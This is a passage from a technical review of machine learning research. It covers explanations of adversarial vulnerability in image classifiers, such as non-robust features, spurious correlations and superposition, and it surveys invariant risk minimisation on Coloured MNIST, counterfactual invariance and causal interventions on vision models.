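The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learned the visible shapes would call the dogs in the test set cats. The 43.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, must therefore come from something in the perturbations that also predicts the label in ordinary images. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because the perturbation can also slightly strengthen robust features of class t. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that obtained a small amount of test accuracy from this leakage.

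They also ran the reverse experiment, starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal features matched those of a training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a classifier with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. Images made with a standard network instead produced a classifier with good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

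Some attacks do not rely on useful non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images, and they claim only that useful non-robust features are sufficient for vulnerability.

### Fragile and spurious are different properties

A non-robust feature need not be spurious. A feature is spurious if its relation to the label changes between environments, whereas its robustness depends on how far an attacker can move it. Suppose that an animal's fur has a faint texture t = 0.01y in every environment, where y is the label, and that the brightness of the background is b = 0.5a, where a equals y in 95 per cent of the training pictures. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.02. The table gives the correlation of each feature with the label.

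| Feature | Training data | Training data, under attack | New place where a equals y in only 5 per cent of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

The texture is a core feature, but unlike the spurious background, it is not robust to the attack. A model that must withstand the attack does better by using the background, so adversarial training on these data would make it rely more on a spurious feature.

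The relabelling experiment doesn't show which kind of feature real attacks exploit. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes from such results that the features are reliably present in real-world data and useful for prediction, although people cannot recognise them. However, the CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the training images. A quirk of how that collection was put together would predict the label in both sets but be spurious anywhere else.

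### The loss under attack in linear regression

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, worked out the effect of adversarial training for linear regression. In their model, the outcome y depends only on the core features and noise, and the spurious features correlate with the core ones. Without an attacker, the best predictor therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

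Let w be the weights and r = y − w·x the prediction error on a clean input. A perturbation δ changes the error to r − w·δ. By Hölder's inequality,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ ‖w‖* ≤ ε‖w‖*,

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, the norm with exponent q such that 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some permitted δ reaches this bound, and the attacker can choose its sign so that it adds to the existing error. The worst-case squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖w‖*)², and its average is

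E[ (|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖*)² ] = E[r²] + 2ε‖w‖* E|r| + ε²‖w‖*².

If the data are Gaussian and r has standard deviation σ, then E|r| = √(2/π) σ. The whole expression is then convex in w, so any local minimum is global. Compared with ordinary regression, the attack adds a penalty on the size of the weights, and this penalty does not depend on which features cause y.

A two-feature example shows what the penalty does. Let y = x₁, and let x₂ be a spurious feature that equals x₁ in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both predict perfectly on clean data, so any difference in their loss under attack comes from ‖w‖*.

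| Attack limit | Dual norm of the weights | Value for (1, 0) | Value for (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁: total change | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ₂: Euclidean length | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞: largest single change | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

With an ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ limit, an attacker who changes one feature can change the other less, so spreading the weight across both reduces the damage. With an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features by ε at once, so spreading the weight doesn't help. How the weight is split does matter under an ℓ∞ limit if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If x₂ = 3x₁, for example, the weights (0, ⅓) also predict perfectly, and their absolute values sum to only ⅓, so the most robust model ignores the core feature entirely.

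The result also holds when the spurious feature x₂ is an imperfect copy of the core feature x₁. Suppose y is x₁ plus noise, x₁ has variance 1, and x₂ has standard deviation s and correlation ρ > 0 with x₁. The penalty pulls w₁, the weight on x₁, below 1, which leaves part of x₁ in the error, and x₂ can predict some of it. Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks, a very small weight on x₂ hardly raises the dual norm, so the best model always uses x₂. Under ℓ∞ attacks, adding weight to either feature raises the dual norm equally, but adding it to x₂ reduces the error ρs times as fast as adding it to x₁, so x₂ receives weight only if ρs > 1. For a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of x₂ must be more than about 1.11 times that of x₁.

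Relying on the spurious feature increases error when the correlation breaks. In the example with the exact copy, suppose that x₁ and x₂ become independent, each with variance 1. The weights (½, ½) then have a mean squared error of ½ on clean data, compared with 0 for the weights (1, 0).

Moayeri and colleagues minimised the same loss numerically with two core and three spurious features. The share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with ε under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlations, the models that used all five features consistently lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core features.

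### Background reliance in trained image classifiers

They next tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, covering two architectures (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two kinds of attack (ℓ₂ and ℓ∞) and five budgets for each attack.

ImageNet-9 contains pictures that keep the original object but take the background from another picture, of either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two versions measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten ℓ₂-trained networks showed a larger difference than standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. For a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ₂ attacks with ε = 5, a random background cut accuracy by 18.9 per cent of its starting value, compared with 9.7 per cent for the standard ResNet-50.

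In Waterbirds, 95 per cent of the training pictures show water birds on water or land birds on land. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer on these pictures. All ten ℓ₂-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger drop in accuracy than standard networks on birds with the unusual background. In both benchmarks, the drop tended to grow with the training budget ε.

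These two tests are good evidence for ℓ₂ training because they change the background and keep the object. A third comparison is harder to interpret. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects, adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would predict. This did not happen on ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur to ImageNet pictures. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to ObjectNet breaking spurious correlations. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, which alters how the objects themselves look.

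The evidence for ℓ∞ training is mixed, which is consistent with the linear model. When Moayeri and colleagues added noise to the object or the background, ℓ∞ training made networks relatively more sensitive to the background on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet, which has a thousand. They conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet, because a small change is enough to make a background fit one of a thousand classes. They did not measure that scale separately, so the conjecture is untested.

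A spurious feature can even make a model more robust to adversarial attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five. Networks trained on data with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the link also held in the test set. Training with the strongest link instead of the weakest raised accuracy up to four times as much under attack as on clean images.

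These results contradict the general claim that spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability, but they don't rule out that some do. As Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge, the backgrounds in their tests may differ from the imperceptible features that other researchers have blamed for attacks. Adversarial training could remove the imperceptible features and increase reliance on backgrounds.

### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

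Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which training on perturbed data has the opposite effect. They study classification with a core feature z₁ and a spurious feature z₂. In the simplest case, both are noisy measurements with variance 1:

z₁ ~ N(yμ₁, 1),  z₂ ~ N(aμ₂, 1),  P(a = y) = ζ

The means μ₁ and μ₂ determine how easily each feature separates its two groups, and ζ is the strength of the spurious correlation. Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change at every step. Wang and colleagues therefore fit one linear classifier to clean data, use it to perturb every training example once, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature carries no information (ζ = ½).

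For an ℓ∞ attack, the second classifier's weights on z₁ and z₂ are proportional to

μ₁ − ε and cμ₂ − ε,

where c is 0 without a spurious correlation and approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect. The attack subtracts the same amount from both, so the smaller one loses the larger share. Take μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignore the change in c that the perturbation itself causes. With c = 0.2, the weight on the spurious feature falls from 0.40 to 0.33 times the weight on the core feature. With c = 0.9, it rises from 1.80 to 1.89 times. An ℓ₂ attack instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it shrinks both weights by about the same share and this benefit does not arise.

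This matches what Wang and colleagues report for ε = 0.01 and means between 0.5 and 3. With a moderate spurious correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced test data over a broad range of means. With a strong correlation, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. The ℓ₂ perturbations gave no consistent improvement. Both kinds of perturbation could reduce accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

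The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In the regression model of Moayeri and colleagues, training on clean data gives the spurious feature no weight, so adversarial training can only increase that weight. Here the core feature is noisy, so a classifier trained on clean data already relies on the spurious feature, and a perturbation can reduce that reliance. This setting is probably closer to real images.

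The practical importance of the gains is uncertain. Wang and colleagues present them only as colour maps, and the gains are likely to be small because the perturbation budget is at most a fiftieth of the means. Standard adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, gave similar patterns, but only on synthetic data with two features. Wang and colleagues did not test photographs, where they say separability is difficult to measure.

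### Interference between features inside the network

A rival account attributes vulnerability to the way a network stores its features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature i as a direction fᵢ in the space of its internal activations. Superposition means that it represents more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. If feature i has activation aᵢ and the directions have length 1, reading out feature j gives

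aⱼ + Σ_{i ≠ j} aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ).

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "cat". Raising each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat", even though none of these features has anything to do with cats and none has to be spurious.

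Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. They call this sparsity an "instrumental variable", but it does not quite qualify as one, because it also changes the inputs they use to measure vulnerability. They acknowledge this and expect the bias to work against their result. Adversarial training at a fixed sparsity reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

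They could neither measure superposition directly nor change it in a full-sized ResNet-18, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks designed to break activations down into a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network. Both results are consistent with superposition causing the vulnerability of real networks, but they don't show that it does.

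*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that interference can be enough to make a network vulnerable to attack. In the paper's artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the largest total, so it can be recalculated after any perturbation. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between directions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction).

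The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. The correlation between prediction and observation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded in the ten-dimensional case, so interference between class directions explains little about the structure of those attacks. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

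Adversarial training may also reduce superposition as a side effect of dropping fragile features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a similar small network 30 features with a large amplitude and 70 with a small one. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak features at each of four sparsity levels, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. The result depends heavily on the design, because the amplitudes differ by a factor of 30, so ignoring a weak feature adds only 1/900 as much squared error as ignoring a strong one. But all the features were independent and equally genuine, so adversarial training selected them by scale, as in the linear model, rather than by whether they were spurious.

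### Observations that would separate the accounts

The result of the relabelling experiment is consistent with either explanation. Gorton and Lewis accept it but suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. A test set from a new environment would be more informative. If the features that attacks exploit are spurious, a network trained on the relabelled images should lose much more accuracy on this test set than a network trained on the original images. If they are fragile core features, the two networks should lose similar shares of their accuracy.

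Another test would change the data while keeping the network's internal directions as similar as possible. If attacks exploit a spurious correlation, removing it from the training data should improve robustness. Under the interference account, robustness should change little unless the directions change too. Moayeri and colleagues' experiment with tinted images is a partial test, in which a stronger spurious correlation improved robustness. However, the experiment used one artificial feature and did not measure interference.

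Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to fragile features that the networks learn from the same data. In an artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on the same kind of data with independent inputs arranged their directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred. These results support interference as the explanation in that task, where independent inputs also leave no spurious correlation to exploit. In photographs, however, shared data could produce both shared features and shared directions, so transfer alone would not distinguish the two explanations.

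The most direct experiment would change superposition in a full-sized image classifier without changing its data or the features it uses. The interference account predicts that robustness would change, and the spurious-feature account predicts that it would not. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. Narrowing a layer, as Stevinson and colleagues did, comes closest, but it can also change which features the network learns.

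## Coloured MNIST: learning features that hold across environments

Which features are spurious depends on the intended use, so a single training set isn't always enough to identify them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, imagine a version of Waterbirds in which every water bird appears on water and every land bird on land. The images and labels would be the same whether the task was to recognise birds or backgrounds, so a training method could not determine the task from them alone.

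Data from a second source can help if the spurious correlation is stronger or weaker there. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) bases a training method on this idea and tests it on Coloured MNIST, an artificial dataset.

### The dataset and its graph

Arjovsky and colleagues made each example from an MNIST digit in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
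2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label Y.
3. Colour the digit red if Y = 1 and green if Y = 0, but swap the colour with probability p.

The swap probability p is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The graph is

digit → Y → colour,  digit → X ← colour,  environment → colour,

where X is the image. As *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) points out, X contains exactly the same information as the shape and the colour together.

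Shape alone predicts the label with 75 per cent accuracy in every environment, because of the label noise. Colour alone is right 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the training environments but only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. Using both features is no more accurate than using the better one. In an equal mixture of the two training environments, colour disagrees with the label 15 per cent of the time. If the shape indicates class 1 and the colour class 0, then

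P(Y = 1 | shape 1, colour 0) = (0.75 × 0.15) / (0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) ≈ 0.35,

so the best guess follows the colour. In the test environment, the same image belongs to class 1 with probability 0.96.

| Rule or training method | Accuracy, training environments (%) | Accuracy, test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone, calculated | 85 | 10 |
| Shape alone, calculated | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
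| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on colour. Its training accuracy exceeded the 85 per cent achievable from shape and colour, presumably because the network memorised some of the noisy labels. Compared with ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation lowered accuracy by 17 points in the training environments but raised it by 50 in the test environment, where it came within about 6 points of a network trained on images without colour.

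The result depends on the high level of label noise. With 5 per cent noise, shape would predict the label correctly 95 per cent of the time, more often than colour does in either training environment. A classifier that relied on the better predictor would then use shape, and reversing the colours would not change its predictions. Coloured MNIST therefore represents problems in which the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does.

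### Why environments can stand for unseen interventions

The environments differ in only one mechanism, P(colour | Y), so moving from one to another is a soft intervention on colour. The test environment is a larger intervention on the same mechanism. A classifier that uses only shape has the same accuracy under all of these interventions, and would keep it even if every digit were red. Identifying which features depend on P(colour | Y) is therefore enough, even without seeing every change to it.

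Arjovsky and colleagues state this more generally. They allow any intervention that keeps the graph free of loops, leaves the expected value of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the noise in Y within a finite range. A predictor is invariant under all such interventions only if it uses just the direct causes of Y, and this predictor also has the lowest worst-case error. An intervention could replace the equation for any other feature with a constant such as a million.

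Comparing the training environments provides evidence about which features a model can safely rely on. If a feature's relation to the label differs between them, it can change again, though a relation that stays the same might still change in a third environment. Splitting one dataset at random provides no such evidence, because both halves have the same distribution. Shuffling can also destroy evidence. For example, the original handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

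Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst error among the training environments, would not solve the problem. Colour is at least 80 per cent accurate in both environments and shape only 75 per cent, so a model trained this way would still rely on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, this method amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training errors. Such training can protect against a reversal of the colours only if the training environments include one.

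### From invariant causal prediction to invariant risk minimisation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction in 2016. It assumes that interventions may change any equation except the one for Y. If we predict Y from its direct causes, the errors should therefore have the same distribution in every environment. For each subset of the measured variables, the method regresses Y on that subset separately in each environment and tests whether the error distributions match.

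Arjovsky and colleagues use three equations to show where this test is too strict:

x₁ := u₁  y := x₁ + u_y  x₂ := y + u₂

The noise terms u₁ and u_y have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while u₂ always has variance 1. The table gives the regression coefficients.

| Variables used to predict y | Coefficients, variance 10 | Coefficients, variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
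| x₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause, x₁, has the same coefficient in both environments. But its errors have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction would reject it. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best prediction rule stay the same.

Images raise two further problems. The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so 20 variables already give more than a million. And pixels do not cause one another in any useful sense, so selecting a subset of them would not isolate the shape of a digit. Invariant risk minimisation instead learns a representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w on top of it:

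min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every training environment e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The constraint requires a single classifier w to be the best for the features Φ(X) in every environment. With squared error or cross-entropy, this means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment where the feature value h occurs.

In Coloured MNIST, a representation that keeps only the colour fails this condition. P(Y = 1 | red) is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, so no single w is optimal in both. A representation that keeps only the shape satisfies the condition, because the label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. A representation that discards the whole image also satisfies it, because P(Y = 1) is 0.5 in both, but its loss is higher.

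### A penalty that a network can minimise

The constraint contains an optimisation problem for every environment, which makes it impractical to enforce while training a network. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it by letting Φ output the prediction itself and reducing w to a single number that multiplies this output. Any rescaling of w can become part of Φ, so we can fix w at 1. If the loss is convex, 1 is the best multiplier in environment e exactly when the derivative of the loss with respect to w is zero there. The practical method, IRMv1, penalises the square of this derivative:

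min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ( d/dw Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1 )² ]

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

To see the effect, code the label, shape and colour as −1 or 1 and let the loss be ½(Φ − Y)². If the prediction is c times the colour, the derivative is

E[(Φ − Y)Φ] = c² − c(1 − 2p).

If the prediction is c times the colour, the penalty is zero at c = 0 in both environments. The only other value that makes it zero is c = 0.6 in the environment with p = 0.2 and c = 0.8 in the one with p = 0.1, so no nonzero c makes it zero in both. If the prediction is c times the shape, the penalty is zero in both at c = 0.5. A large λ therefore rules out a prediction based on colour alone but permits one based on shape alone.

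### Where the penalty falls short of the objective

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the penalty can also permit harmful mixtures of shape and colour. They reduce Coloured MNIST to two bits, a shape that disagrees with the label with probability α and a colour that disagrees with probability β. Suppose a predictor outputs u when shape and colour both indicate class 1, and v when the shape indicates class 1 but the colour does not. For the opposite images it outputs −u and −v. The derivative is then zero if

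[1 − α − β(1 − 2α)]u² + [α + β(1 − 2α)]v² = (1 − α − β)u + (β − α)v.

Both sides are linear in β, so an equation that holds for two values of β holds for all of them, and further environments add no constraint. Subtracting the equations for two environments leaves two possibilities:

u = v  or  u + v = 1/(1 − 2α)

If u = v, the predictor ignores colour. But when α = 0.1, the other possibility also has solutions, one of which is u ≈ 0.956 and v ≈ 0.294. This predictor depends on colour and has zero penalty. Kamath and colleagues trained on environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, where it has the lowest loss among the zero-penalty solutions, and they then reversed the colours:

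| Share of examples in which colour disagrees with the label | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, full objective (shape only) | Loss, penalty with unlimited λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 25 per cent (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 90 per cent (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The penalty allows this because it only measures whether multiplying every prediction by the same factor would reduce the loss. With β = 0.2, when both features indicate class 1, the prediction is 0.956, slightly above the average label of 0.946. When only the shape indicates class 1, the prediction is 0.294, below the average label of 0.385. A larger multiplier would worsen the first prediction and improve the second, and the two effects on the loss cancel. The full objective compares the predictions separately for each feature value, so it rules out this predictor.

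The practical damage in this example is limited, because all three predictors in the table choose the same class for every image and so differ in confidence but not in accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the matching version of Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. Solving the equations for other values of α shows that, with squared error, these extra solutions exist only when the label noise is below about 15 per cent, so the original dataset, with 25 per cent noise, avoids the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that non-invariant predictors might satisfy the penalty, and suggested allowing non-linear classifiers w.

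Limited data cause a separate problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with 25 per cent label noise and changed the probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. After this change, the only predictor that exactly satisfied the linear version of the constraint was the one that always outputs zero. In practice, λ has to be large enough to discourage using colour but small enough to tolerate sampling error, and in 2021 Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

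### How many environments does the objective need?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied the objective with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, a label y of −1 or 1 comes with invariant features z_c and environment-dependent features z_e:

z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c² I),  z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e² I),  x = f(z_c, z_e)

Only μ_e and σ_e change between environments. Suppose that f and the representation are linear and that z_e has d_e dimensions. The solution with the lowest loss then uses only the invariant features if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer environments, it generally relies on z_e as well.

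For example, let the environment-dependent features be greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. In one country, pictures of cows are greener than other pictures (μ = (1, 0)), and in another they are brighter (μ = (0, 1)). Greenness plus brightness has the same relation to the label in both countries, so the objective allows it, and using it lowers the loss. In a third country, where pictures of cows are browner (μ = (−1, 0)), the sum is misleading. Training data from the third country would rule it out. Each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination has to satisfy, and once the equations outnumber the features, there is usually no solution.

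Coloured MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, which may help explain why the method works there. Photographs can differ in far more ways than there are environments in a typical dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environment-dependent features can satisfy the constraint with lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

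For non-linear data, they construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all features elsewhere. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so training could hardly distinguish it from a truly invariant predictor. In a sufficiently different test environment, it behaves like an ordinary predictor on almost every input. If the correlations reverse strongly enough there, nearly all its predictions are wrong.

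This theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training a network would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. On the general concern about how many environments are needed, Arjovsky and colleagues cite experiments in which two were enough. They suggest that in such problems only the causal features can give matching predictions in both environments, but they have no proof for the non-linear case.

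### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, propose a method that needs only one environment but requires a record of the variable Z that should not matter. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

For example, a model that predicts how many readers will find a shoe review helpful should perhaps give the same answer if "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".

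Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so nobody can check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that ordinary data can test. Let X* be the part of the input that Z does not affect, so that a counterfactually invariant predictor depends only on X*. Suppose also that an unmeasured confounder C links Y and Z. The two causal directions then give different graphs:

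Causal: X* → Y ← C → Z

Anticausal: X* ← Y ← C → Z

In the causal graph, Y is a collider and blocks the path, so f(X) must be independent of Z. In the anticausal graph, the path is open until we condition on Y, so f(X) must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. Fairness researchers call the unconditional version demographic parity and the conditional version equalised odds.

Using the wrong condition can penalise a perfect model, since even correct predictions can correlate with an attribute such as age, as they do for Parkinson's disease. In one of Veitch and colleagues' tasks, a model predicts whether a review is about clothing. This task is anticausal because the product influences the text. If clothing reviews are more often negative, a classifier that is always right violates the unconditional version of the condition but satisfies the conditional one.

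An analyst choosing the condition has to know how the label and the nuisance factor came to be associated, because the causal direction between input and label is not always enough. In Coloured MNIST, the conditional version is correct even though the shape causes the label. The path shape → Y → colour is a chain, so shape and colour are independent only after conditioning on Y. Veitch and colleagues also use the conditional version for some causal problems in which the association arises from how the data were selected.

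Veitch and colleagues tested the conditional and unconditional versions as training penalties on BERT, a language model. In one experiment, an anticausal task, they altered "the" and "a" in product reviews to carry a spurious signal about the rating. With the conditional penalty, reversing the signal changed as few as 1.4 per cent of predictions. With the unconditional penalty, it changed 2.8 per cent at best, and accuracy on familiar data fell greatly. In the clothing task, they swapped positive and negative adjectives, and the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap than it was with no penalty.

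They created the associations in these reviews themselves, so they could easily choose the right graph. Their test on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, is closer to ordinary use because its spurious correlation arose when people wrote the sentences. Pairs with a negation such as "not" in the second sentence are much more likely to be labelled "contradiction". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples with little loss of overall accuracy, but the unconditional penalty did not help.

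Either condition is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, so a model can pass the test and still respond to Z. Invariance can also discard useful information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment can't use this extra detail, even if it is helpful in every environment.

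### Comparisons with ordinary training

The accuracy of 66.9 per cent on Coloured MNIST overstates what invariant risk minimisation achieves without knowledge of the test environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, but did not tune ordinary training this way. When Kamath and colleagues tried random settings for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss on the original dataset. But choosing settings by the training environments alone would have selected a network worse than one that always outputs zero.

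*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for settings chosen by cross-validation, with one environment held out at a time. In the environment with reversed colours, invariant risk minimisation reached 23.1 per cent accuracy (with a spread of 10.7 points), compared with 10.0 per cent for ordinary training and 10.2 per cent for group distributionally robust optimisation. Model-based domain generalisation (MBDG), which uses an image model to generate counterfactual versions of the training pictures, was on average nearly 30 points more accurate than each method it was compared with. An image model adds information about how pictures can change, which the two colour frequencies do not provide.

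*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead estimates the highest error rate that could occur if only the assignment of colours changed. This worst-case error rate was about 95 per cent for ordinary training, 90 per cent for group distributionally robust optimisation and 65 per cent for invariant risk minimisation. Random guessing has an error rate of 50 per cent, so invariant risk minimisation reduced the reliance on colour without removing it. The paper's own algorithm searches for the worst environment that the graph permits, adds data from it and trains again. After two rounds, the training data contain opposite correlations between colour and label, so colour no longer reliably predicts the label. This method uses the graph directly, but it requires knowing in advance that the colour mechanism can change.

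On more realistic benchmarks, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021, cited by Kamath and colleagues) found that ordinary training with modern networks and data augmentation matched the best methods designed for new environments. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues had given a reason to expect this result. When people label pictures by looking at them, the picture determines the label almost completely, and the same rule holds in every environment, so a network that learns the rule needs no invariance penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to matter more when the label does not come from looking at the picture, as when a model predicts from an X-ray what a biopsy will find.

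Tabular data is closer to the setting Peters and colleagues designed invariant causal prediction for, because the columns of a table can be actual causes and effects. But Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, found that on tabular tasks, predictors that used only causal features did not transfer better than those that used all features.

This can happen even when the causal theory is correct, because a model that uses only causes predicts better only when the changes are large, as in the regression example of Cai and colleagues. In Coloured MNIST, a classifier that follows colour beats one that follows shape in any new environment where the colours disagree with the labels less than 25 per cent of the time. The differences between real datasets may be similarly small.

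*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for predicting how well models will perform on unfamiliar data, likewise concludes that no current algorithm has significantly outperformed ordinary training in experiments. That may be too sweeping, since Li and colleagues reported gains for generative classifiers, but those classifiers do not use environments or an invariance penalty.

Another response is to stop requiring full invariance. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) adds a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour directly affects the label, by an amount that varies between environments. Colour is then a useful cause, but its unstable relation to the label breaks the assumption behind invariant risk minimisation. The paper's method models the environment explicitly so it can use colour in this version and avoid relying on it in the version where colour is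 spurious. This evidence also comes from coloured digits, where the designers control what varies.

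## Testing vision models by intervening on the scene

Researchers can also use causal interventions to measure how a finished model behaves, without trying to repair it. They change something and record how the output changes. The meaning of the result depends on whether they changed a pixel, a part of the network, a camera setting or an object in the scene.

### Interventions on pixels and filters

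Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*, measured how much single units inside a network affect its output. They inserted an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, into an image classifier, hoping that each compressed unit would stand for a recognisable concept. The effect of intervening on a unit is

P(output | do(unit = x′), Z) − P(output | Z),

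where Z is the other evidence, and they averaged this over the unit's values. For one unit in a classifier of chest X-rays, the effect was about 0.014. It shrank to about −0.00001 when they masked a random 10 per cent of each image, and to about −0.000006 under FGSM. Yang and colleagues suggest that such changes could help to identify attacked images. But masking made the effect vanish just as an attack did, so a tiny effect could also mean that part of the image is missing.

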